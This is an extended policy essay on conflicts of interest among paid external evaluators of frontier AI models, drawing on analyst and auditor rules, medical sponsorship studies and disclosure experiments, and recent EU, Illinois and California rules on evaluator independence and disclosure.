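Many AI papers appear first on arXiv, a free online repository. Its moderators check that a paper is on topic and looks like scholarly work, but they don't peer-review it. arXiv has no disclosure form, and authors can choose whether to include a funding statement. Epoch AI's FrontierMath paper first appeared there, without any mention of OpenAI.

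Even researchers who worry about conflicts of interest may omit a competing-interest statement from their own papers. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) propose that private evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement". They are concerned about companies that sell training data to developers and also rank those developers' models. As an example, they reproduce a web page showing OpenAI and Cohere as customers of Scale AI, which was evaluating both. Their own paper has no funding or competing-interest statement. Maini lists an affiliation with DatologyAI, but readers can see why it might matter only if they know that this company also works on training data.

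The researchers tested how such a tie could bias a ranking even if everyone acted in good faith. Two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stood in for the expert staff of two rival data companies. Each answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a copy of the same small model on each set of answers. Both copies then responded to 805 new requests, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged which response was better.

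Claude preferred the copy trained on its own answers in 61% of the contests, while GPT-4o preferred its own copy in 51%, no better than chance. Bansal and Maini calculate a self-bias of 10.5% for Claude and 12.9% for GPT-4o, and suggest that the gap may reflect a difference between the two models. But both figures come from the same 93-contest disagreement between the judges, divided by different totals. The judges' preferences differed in the direction one would expect from self-preference, but the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from each judge, or that human experts would behave the same way. Bansal and Maini also note that they saw no such effect in Scale AI's actual rankings. Still, the result is a good reason for an evaluator to disclose whether it sold training data to the developer, and whether the same people wrote the data and graded the model.

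Much of the evaluation of frontier models is published outside conferences, in an evaluator's blog post or a developer's system card, where no editor requires a disclosure form. OpenAI's staff did review METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, but they were looking for confidential material, and a developer has little reason to ask whether an evaluator's staff hold shares in it. Evaluators can have every contributor complete something like ICMJE's form before the work starts and publish the answers with the report. Developers could then link to the answers wherever they cite the findings.

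### Analysts and auditors

Two groups of finance professionals publish judgements about companies that others rely on, and US regulators treat their conflicts of interest quite differently.

Stock analysts write reports recommending that investors buy or sell a company's shares. Many work for firms that also want to sell that company services, such as help with issuing new shares. Under Regulation AC, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2003, an analyst must certify in each report that it accurately reflects their personal views, and whether any of their pay was, is or will be related to those views. If so, the analyst must disclose the source, amount and purpose of the payment, and warn that it could have influenced the recommendation.

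An evaluator could borrow the first certification almost word for word. The point of asking for a signature is that signing would be awkward for anyone who had softened a conclusion to please the developer.

Rule 2241 of FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, also requires analysts' reports to disclose whether the analyst or a member of their household has a financial interest in the company, whether the analyst's firm owns 1% or more of the company's shares, and whether the firm has received investment-banking fees from the company in the past twelve months or expects to in the next three. Disclosing expected fees is a useful addition to ICMJE's form, which covers only the past.

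The rule also limits what the company may see before publication. The company can check sections of a draft for factual errors, but not the summary, the rating or the target price. An evaluator could similarly show a developer the draft's description of the model and the test conditions, and withhold the conclusions. The developer might reasonably object that conclusions can also reveal secrets, so this would work best for evaluations that rely on little confidential material.

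Firms must also publish how many of their ratings amount to "buy", "hold" and "sell", and what share of the companies in each group were recent investment-banking clients. Evaluators could similarly publish how their findings differ between developers who paid for the work and those who didn't. If an evaluator found serious problems in one of ten models whose developers paid, and in six of ten whose developers didn't, readers would want an explanation. Differences between the models might account for the gap, but readers couldn't see the pattern from the disclosures in a single report.

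Auditors are a closer match for an evaluator that charges developers, because they are paid by the company whose accounts they check. Rule 3526 of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors of listed companies, requires an audit firm to describe in writing any relationship with the client that might reasonably bear on its independence, before taking on the client and at least once a year afterwards. The firm must give this description to the client's audit committee, a group of board members who oversee the accounts and the auditor, and discuss the likely effects with them. Investors don't normally see the description.

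The SEC's Rule 2-01 bars other ties altogether. Its general test is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could be impartial. It also prohibits specific ties, such as audit team members owning shares in the client, or the firm keeping the client's books and then auditing them. The lead partner must leave the audit after five years and stay off it for another five. A member of the audit team must generally sit out one annual audit before taking a senior financial job at the client.

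| Tie | Stock analyst | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the company | Allowed with limits, and disclosed to readers | Barred for the audit team and their immediate families |
| Pay that depends on the opinion | Disclosed under Regulation AC, though FINRA bars some kinds | Barred |
| Other paid work for the company | Disclosed to readers | Some kinds barred; the audit committee must approve the rest |

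### Choosing between readers, an overseer and a ban

Disclosure to readers works for ties they can weigh for themselves, such as a flat fee that makes up 12% of an evaluator's income. Some readers won't mind the fee, and others will want a second opinion. Disclosure works badly for ties that take a lot of context to interpret, or that involve the private lives of people who didn't write the report.

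An overseer can handle those better, because it can ask follow-up questions, see names and demand changes before publication. An audit committee that learns of a partner's close friendship with the client's finance chief can insist on a different partner. Readers can only discount the report after it is published. But readers have to trust the overseer, and Baselga's case shows that what an overseer knows may do little to help them. An audit committee belongs to the company being audited, but it has a legal duty to shareholders, who generally want accurate accounts. A committee of an AI developer's board would owe no similar duty to members of the public whom the developer's model might harm, so an evaluator's overseer should not be part of the developer.

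Of the three, only a ban removes the incentive. It suits ties that are easy to avoid but whose effects are hard to judge. If a developer promised a bonus for a favourable result, readers who knew the exact amount still wouldn't know how much to discount the report. Evaluators don't need such bonuses, and Apollo Research and SecureBio already refuse them. The case for copying the auditors' ban on other business is almost as strong, at least for large firms with many possible clients. Accenture, which also promotes Anthropic's tools, would probably not count as independent if it were Anthropic's auditor.

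Bans on past employment would do much more harm, because AI evaluation is a far smaller field than auditing. An evaluator with such ties would do better to give an outside overseer the names and details, and describe the ties to readers by role.

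## Whether disclosure corrects for bias

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that disclosure is part of virtually every policy on conflicts of interest. Disclosure protects readers only if they adjust for a conflict by roughly the right amount, and if disclosing it doesn't make the author more biased. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly in medicine and in laboratory games about advice. A team of economists has also tested the effect of changing the incentive itself.

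### Sponsors and favourable results

How much readers should adjust depends on how much funding affects findings. The best evidence on this concerns drugs and medical devices. Most reports of clinical trials declare who funded them, so researchers can sort trials by sponsor and compare the results, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, covered 75 papers of this kind. It was published by Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. Its main measure was the risk ratio, which here is the share of industry-sponsored studies with a given outcome divided by the share of other studies with it. The ratio was 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) for results showing that the product worked, and 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) for favourable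 overall conclusions. So if 50 out of 100 independently funded studies found that the product worked, about 64 out of 100 industry-sponsored studies would.

The review says that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but its comparison can't establish that, because sponsors weren't assigned at random. A company may mostly fund trials of drugs it already expects to work, which would produce more favourable results without any bias. It may also bias the evidence by choosing a weak drug as the comparison or by not publishing its failures. The review did rule out some explanations, since industry studies were no worse on most standard measures of method and were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got which treatment. A reader who checked only the usual signs of quality would therefore have missed whatever caused the difference.

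Part of the difference may come from how authors describe their results. Conclusions agreed with results less often in industry-sponsored studies, with a risk ratio of 0.83. A review of animal experiments on statins, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, found an odd version of the same pattern. The industry-sponsored experiments measured smaller benefits, yet 18 out of 19 of them reached conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 out of 28 of the others. (With so few studies, that last difference could just about be chance.)

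The share of a trial's funding that comes from industry may matter too. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* compared 303 trials funded entirely by industry with 106 funded partly by industry. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the first group and 80% of the second, a risk ratio of about 1.15. The paper reports this as an odds ratio of 2.9, which isn't directly comparable with Cochrane's risk ratios.

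None of these ratios can be applied directly to AI evaluation. Drug companies often design the trials they pay for and analyse the data, while an evaluator like SecureBio makes those decisions itself, which should make the effect of money smaller. But an AI evaluator also has more freedom to choose its prompts, tools and scoring rules, so one that wanted to please a developer would have more ways to do it. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities are also looking for harm, and the medical evidence is weakest on harms. Only four papers in the Cochrane review compared results on harms, and the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the effect could go in either direction.

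The finding about conclusions probably applies best to AI evaluations, because it doesn't depend on the details of drug trials. A reader who learns that a developer paid for a report can check whether its summary is more reassuring than its scores.

### Advisers who disclose a conflict

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) argues that disclosure can also make a conflicted person's advice more biased. The experiment involved guessing the value of coins in jars, and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full results.

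The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Estimators saw each of six jars for about ten seconds, from about three feet away, and earned more for closer guesses. Advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Each adviser gave an estimator a suggested value in writing.

In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. In the other two groups, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Estimators in one of those two groups saw a note in large bold type, directly under the suggestion, telling them how the adviser was paid.

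| Average across the jars | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

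Disclosure raised the suggestions of conflicted advisers by $4, although their private estimates hardly changed. Estimators who knew about the conflict moved only about $2.50 further from the advice, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. They made larger errors and earned about a fifth less than estimators who didn't know about the conflict.

Cain suggests two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. They may do so strategically, inflating their advice because they expect the estimator to discount it. They may also feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned, an effect called moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later experiments on both mechanisms.

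Students tended to undervalue the coin jars, which held $18.16 on average, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. An estimator who sensibly discounted inflated advice could end up further from the right answer. Cain partly dealt with this problem by measuring errors against what the honest advisers thought the jars were worth. On that measure, disclosure still increased the average error, from $4.52 to $6.20.

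He then ran a version with 261 people and four real houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each adviser kept the same estimator for all four rounds, and advisers had to copy out the disclosure by hand. Advisers paid for high guesses suggested about $236,000 on average without disclosure and $255,000 with it. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly more after a disclosure, which tended to make their estimates more accurate, but the advice they had to correct was also about $19,000 higher.

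Even a clear warning may not cancel the influence of a number. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students learned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high or low answer. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. If a headline says that a model's time horizon is 270 hours, a note about who paid for the measurement may not stop that number from influencing readers.

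AI evaluators differ from these advisers in ways that should reduce bias. Apollo Research and SecureBio refuse payment that depends on the outcome, which the conflicted advisers received. Evaluators also publish under their organisation's name and often describe their methods, so inventing a result would be riskier for them than for an anonymous student. Moral licensing is probably more likely than strategic exaggeration to affect evaluators, because it doesn't have to be deliberate. An evaluator that has already told readers about a developer's fee may feel less need to object to a softened sentence.

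### Readers who adjust too little or too much

Experiments on readers of medical research have had conflicting results on whether disclosure affects their judgments. *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility* describes one where readers of the medical journal *BMJ* received an article about treating shingles. In one version, the authors declared that they worked for a (fictional) drug company, and in the other they declared no competing interests. Readers of the first version found the article less valid and less believable.

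Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) also varied the rigour of the trials that physicians read about. The physicians trusted industry-funded trials less, however rigorous they were. This is the main evidence that disclosure can unfairly discredit sound work. By contrast, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that such statements had a large effect on the doctors' confidence in a study's conclusions.

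Participants in experiments like these may guess what the researchers are interested in and react more strongly than they would at work. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial that avoided much of this problem by taking place inside the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. For more than three years, the journal's software sent authors' answers to the standard disclosure form to some reviewers but not others. The trial covered 838 reviewers and 1,480 real manuscripts, and the main analysis compared the two groups' ratings of the same papers.

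Reviewers who saw the disclosures gave an average rating of 2.74 out of 5, and those who didn't gave 2.70. For papers whose authors had declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85, a difference of 0.11 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.26), so the disclosure didn't lower the ratings by much. The journal's editors had earlier said that it would typically take a difference of 0.4 points to change their decision on a paper.

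In a follow-up survey, 78% of the reviewers who had received the information remembered seeing it, and reviewers strongly believed they could correct for a conflict once they knew about it. But John and colleagues point out that nobody had told them how. A reviewer who learns of a consulting fee could reject the paper, check its statistics more closely or ask for a second opinion, and there is no agreement about which is right.

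The reviewers in the trial may have been right not to change their ratings, because perhaps few of the papers with a declared conflict had any bias to correct. Many of the declared ties were to governments, universities or non-profits, and only 115 of the 525 papers with a conflict reported commercial funding. The trial also had too few papers of each type to tell whether reviewers treated drug-company money differently.

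Readers of AI evaluations could easily make both mistakes. A biosecurity specialist may, like the reviewers, read a disclosure and feel sure they have allowed for it without changing their judgement. A campaigner may dismiss a careful report because the developer paid for it. Expertise only partly protects against these mistakes. Cain cites research in which a house's listing price influenced even professional estate agents' valuations.

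Readers can use the Cochrane figures to roughly estimate a reasonable adjustment. If money caused the whole difference between industry-sponsored and other studies, it would account for about 14 of every 64 favourable results in sponsored studies, or roughly one in five. That would justify doubting a reassuring result somewhat more, but not ignoring it. The right figure for an AI evaluation could be higher or lower.

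Readers who discount disclosed conflicts too heavily also penalise honest evaluators. Suppose two evaluators take the same fee and only one discloses it. If readers dismiss the report with the disclosure and trust the other, the evaluator who disclosed the fee loses business for doing so. This is a good reason to require the same disclosure from every evaluator.

### Conditions that help

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, write that some experiments suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms can reduce the perverse effects of disclosure. They are sceptical of these results, arguing that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. An AI evaluator's bias is more likely to be an unconscious preference for the convenient scoring rule, which readers would find much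 harder to recognise.

The public gets feedback on some AI evaluation findings but not others. If an evaluator reports that a model can't complete a task and thousands of users then complete it with the model, everyone can see the mistake. But the public will probably never find out whether an evaluator was right to report that a model gives no serious help with biological weapons. In the coin-jar experiment, three rounds of feedback didn't noticeably help the estimators, although Cain warns that three rounds may be too few to tell.

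Competition and reputation might also keep advisers honest. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars to study advisers with a reputation to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But the clients in their experiment were the people who used the advice. When a developer pays an AI evaluator, the client is the company under evaluation, and competition could reward the most lenient evaluator.

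Disclosure can be useful even if individual readers correct poorly for bias. John and colleagues suggest that editors could use it to choose papers to scrutinize more closely, watchdogs could use it to study the link between ties and findings, and researchers who know they will have to disclose a conflict might avoid it. The Cochrane review depended on funding statements. If AI evaluators published theirs consistently, researchers could eventually study them in a similar way.

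The deterrent can also fail. Cain warns that people may go to some trouble to avoid the technical conditions that trigger a disclosure. For example, a rule that covered only fees would give a developer and an evaluator a reason to replace fees with free model use.

### Gujarat's environmental auditors

In Gujarat, India, highly polluting factories must submit a yearly environmental audit by an auditor they choose and pay. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement over two years.

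Regulators, auditors and factories already knew about the conflict of interest, and all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. The regulator's review of the audits was mostly a formality. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper one would cost a typical textile plant about 40,000, so some auditors presumably weren't taking all the measurements.

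Gujarat also had several of the safeguards that people propose for AI evaluators, but they evidently weren't enough. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for false reports.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

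- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
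- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some factories under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors there had reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit, and 73% as only just within it. The back-checks found 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

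The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement can't be due only to better auditors joining the experiment. The incentives changed what auditors reported, even though their qualifications and ties to the industry stayed the same.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at the others. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the average reduction, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

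Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But the researchers expected the parts to depend on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would stay valuable even with back-checks, and if nobody checked the readings, a factory could bribe the auditor.

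### What would carry over to AI evaluators

Pooled funding for AI evaluators would copy the package's central payment and the assignment of evaluators by someone other than the developer. It would leave out the back-checks and the accuracy bonus, so there is no good reason to expect an 80% improvement from pooling alone.

Back-checks look feasible for many tests. If an evaluator reports 50 results, five of them wrong, a second organisation that repeats ten chosen at random has about a 69% chance of repeating at least one of the wrong ones. After the model's release, it could run some of the tests through an ordinary customer account without asking the developer. Tests on versions without safeguards would still need the developer's cooperation. The second organisation would also need the first one's prompts and tools, because otherwise a different score might reflect a difference in elicitation.

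A bonus for accuracy would be much harder to copy in AI evaluation. The engineers in Gujarat could measure the same chemical at the same pipe, but no equivalent measurement shows whether a model would help someone build a weapon. METR calculated three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same runs, and they differed by a factor of more than 20. A bonus for agreeing with a second evaluator might lead both to use the same conventional methods and miss the same dangers.

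The biggest difference between Gujarat's audits and AI evaluations is that AI developers can usually turn an evaluator away. Gujarat's factories faced closure if they didn't submit an audit, and those in the experiment couldn't dismiss the auditor assigned to them. Copying Gujarat's random assignment for AI would therefore also require guaranteeing evaluators access.

The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that acted on bad results. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories. More honest AI evaluations would make models safer only if bad findings had consequences for the developer.

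### Measuring the effect in AI evaluation

The two AI experiments described earlier come fairly close to measuring these effects. Bansal and Maini tested whether a judge prefers a model trained on its own answers, and Singh and colleagues showed how private testing can inflate a leaderboard score. Neither experiment compared paid with unpaid evaluators of the same model, or short with long periods of access.

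A comparison like Cochrane's would need far more evaluations than the field has produced. Researchers would need roughly 200 evaluations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 64% favourable results. METR's index of its own risk assessments lists fifteen. Even a fairly large effect of money could therefore go unnoticed for years.

An experiment could provide an answer sooner. A government institute or a foundation could give several teams the same openly available model and the same question, and randomly give each team three days or three weeks. It could also tell some teams that the model's developer would choose one of them for a paid contract afterwards. Each team would produce many scores, so the experiment wouldn't need hundreds of evaluations, but it would need enough teams to separate the effect of these terms from differences in skill. The teams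 would have to know they were in some kind of study, which might make them behave better than usual.

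## What AI laws and codes require and who checks

The European Union, Illinois and California have adopted rules on outside checks of frontier models since mid-2025. Most of these rules bind developers and affect evaluators indirectly, by limiting whom a developer can hire and requiring it to report on the arrangement.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons. The European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to do this. Signing the Code is optional, and developers can show compliance by other methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Fines are for breaking the Act, not the Code, and can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.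 The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, a developer that has signed must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test its model, in addition to its own tests. A developer is exempt if its model is no riskier than a suitable earlier model, or if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still couldn't appoint a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

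An adequately qualified evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models, and good information security, and must agree to protect any confidential material it uses. Under a glossary entry on independence, the evaluator can have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and must be free from the developer's control in reaching conclusions, with the help of contract terms and suitable conflict-of-interest policies.

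The Code doesn't specify how much of an evaluator's income must come from one developer to count as "dependence". Presumably 60% would count and 2% wouldn't, but the threshold between them is unclear. The Code also doesn't specify whether free model use counts, or what makes a conflict-of-interest policy suitable.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, has asked for help with the definition. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June, invited experts to an online workshop on the independence and qualifications of external evaluators, tentatively scheduled for 15 July. Applicants needed a record of evaluating these models or writing influential work on the subject. Evaluators could therefore help decide who is independent enough to evaluate, as they did with AEF-1, but here a public authority has the final say.

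A strict definition could reduce outside testing because of the exception for failed searches. If the AI Office ruled out everyone who had recently worked for a developer or taken its money, fewer evaluators would qualify, and more developers could search for 20 days, find nobody and release a model without any outside test. While the field is so small, it's probably better to accept evaluators with modest ties and require them to disclose those ties in full.

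Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) object in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. This is a fair criticism of its rules on access to a model's inner workings, but the Code is more specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. An evaluator that had three days can therefore tell readers how far that is below the Code's figure.

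A developer must report most of the required information about its evaluators to the AI Office in a Model Report. The developer describes the access it gave them, or arranges for them to tell the AI Office directly. It also explains why it chose them, or why it used none, and includes any available reports from evaluators. The AI Office receives all this without redactions, except where national security law requires redactions.

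The public gets much less, because a developer must publish a summary of its Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the risk assessment and safeguards in general terms, but the Code doesn't require it to name the evaluators or mention their ties, so readers still depend on what the evaluators publish themselves.

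### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US law to make large AI developers hire an outside auditor, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and the audits start in 2028. Cooley (2026) describes it as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work.

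The auditor examines the developer's internal controls and compliance with the law. The audit provisions don't require it to test a model. Because developers write their own safety frameworks, an auditor could truthfully report that a company had complied with an undemanding one. Readers who see "passed an independent audit" may think someone outside the company found the model safe.

The enrolled bill published by the Illinois General Assembly bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the results. The auditor must also show competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm could meet that condition by hiring specialists.

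The audit report must disclose quite a lot about the auditor:

- a list of the people involved
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have
- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The list doesn't include the fee or the firm's other business with the developer. A consultancy that sells the developer's products might argue that it only has to list its employees' conflicts, not its own. The wording doesn't make clear whether a contract to sell those products is a "financial interest", which would disqualify the consultancy altogether.

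Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. It can redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. But the auditor doesn't have to say whether the redactions affect the report's conclusions.

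State officials may not see much more than the public. The developer sends them the redacted report, and the same redactions can apply if they ask to see the full one. But the law exempts unredacted audit reports that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some. The rules on what the EU's AI Office can see are clearer.

The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% would cost the same company about fifteen times as much.

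SB 315 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This prohibition could cover a developer that quotes an outside evaluation's finding of "no significant uplift" without saying that the model was tested with its safeguards on. An evaluator that wrote the same sentence would not violate it, because it applies only to developers.

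### California and the White House accord

Illinois's law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California's SB 53, passed in 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both laws require a large developer to summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. A developer could comply by saying that none were involved. If some were, it doesn't have to disclose what it paid them. SB 53 carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation but doesn't require an audit.

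California has since also begun to regulate evaluators. SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The law lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organisations", which check whether an AI system meets set requirements. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), applicants must demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers do not have to use a designated organisation. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

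According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 813 covered both audits of compliance with state law and assessments against an "advanced safety standard". Readers would learn very different things from the two, so a designated organisation should state in its report which kind it carried out.

Kalkar and colleagues work for evaluation organisations, which stand to gain if governments make developers pay for more evaluation. They list these affiliations on the first page of their paper. Their October 2026 survey of US legislation includes several other measures.

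| Measure | Status | Who would approve evaluators | Would developers have to use them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection, for a pilot with up to five organisations | No |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | Nobody yet; the state will study the idea | No |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Attorney General | No |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | It proposes audits twice a year |
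| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Department of Commerce | Yes, twice a year for very large developers |

In Connecticut, a company that passes verification can use the result as evidence in civil cases. This makes a favourable report more valuable to the company, and it becomes more important for a court to know who paid for it. The federal discussion draft would protect verification organisations from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. Evaluators could then publish harsh findings with less fear of being sued, but someone harmed by a careless report would have little remedy.

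The White House accord of September 2026 has no legal force. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Kalkar and colleagues say it endorses the present system, in which developers choose and pay their own evaluators, and warn that it could reduce the value of independent verification. A company that advertised its compliance while ignoring the accord might face a deception claim from the Federal Trade Commission. Such a claim would enforce the accord only indirectly and wouldn't give readers any details about the auditor.

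### Registers and accreditation

Even a law that required full disclosure would need someone to check whether the evaluator's answers were true.

A public register is the easiest way to help people check what evaluators disclose about themselves. If evaluators had to file their income sources, directors and recent clients every year, a journalist could take a few minutes to check a report against the evaluator's entry. California's registry could develop in this direction. But a listing may show only that the evaluator filed a form, and readers can easily mistake it for official approval.

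Illinois has a stricter register for developers. From 2027, a large developer must file a statement each year and whenever the information materially changes. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. After a hearing, the state's emergency management agency can itself fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information. Officials could compare the listed owners with an auditor's donors or shareholders. A similar register of evaluators would let officials also start with an evaluator's owners and look for ties to developers.

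Accreditation means an outside body examines an evaluator's work before approving it. Kalkar and colleagues propose accrediting evaluators for particular kinds of work, so an organisation approved to assess AI tutors would need separate approval to assess hacking ability. Individual evaluators would take proficiency tests like those used in forensic laboratories. Where possible, the tests would be mixed into ordinary work so that evaluators didn't know which cases were real. For example, an accreditor could give an evaluator a model with a hidden ability and see whether the evaluator found it.

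According to Kalkar and colleagues, neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting AI evaluators exist yet. The people examining evaluators for accreditation would also have to come from the small group who understand the work, many of whom know each other and the developers' staff.

Accreditation also tests skill more easily than it prevents bias. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid government-designated agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. Despite their official status, the agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages. Certification didn't prevent bias among Gujarat's factory auditors either.

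### Signed declarations and second evaluators

Signing a declaration makes it harder for an evaluator to claim later that it forgot or misunderstood the question. In Illinois the lead auditor signs to certify the results of the audit, and the same signature could easily cover the list of conflicts. But declarations don't work if nobody can discover a lie. Reporters could check José Baselga's statements against drug companies' payment records, but no such records exist for AI evaluators.

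A second evaluator can check the first one's work for bad results rather than hidden ties. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending disputed findings to a panel of one or more approved organisations that took no part in the original evaluation. Companies would pay into a reserve fund that covers the review, but neither they nor the original evaluator could block it. The idea comes from the UK Financial Conduct Authority's power to order an independent expert review of a firm at the firm's expense.

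The body that approves evaluators would also inspect some of their past work. It would choose some evaluations at random and others because the stakes were high or someone had made a credible complaint. It could accept an evaluation, accept it with corrections or find it materially deficient. An organisation that failed repeatedly could lose its approval.

The random inspections matter most for catching leniency, because a developer has reason to complain about a harsh report but won't complain about one that missed a danger. If inspectors reviewed a random 5% of evaluations, an organisation that carried out twelve a year would have about a 46% chance of at least one review each year.

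A second evaluator can still make the same mistake as the first, especially if both use the same tests or want work from the same developer. It may also find every score correct and never learn that the lead evaluator was negotiating for a job.

### Whistleblowers and corrections

Some facts, such as a promise of future work in return for a mild summary, come out only if an insider reports them. SB 315 bars developers from stopping or punishing "covered employees" who make certain reports to the authorities. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defined these as employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. The provision seems to be written for the developer's own staff, so someone at an outside evaluator who saw a developer suppress a finding might have no protection under it.

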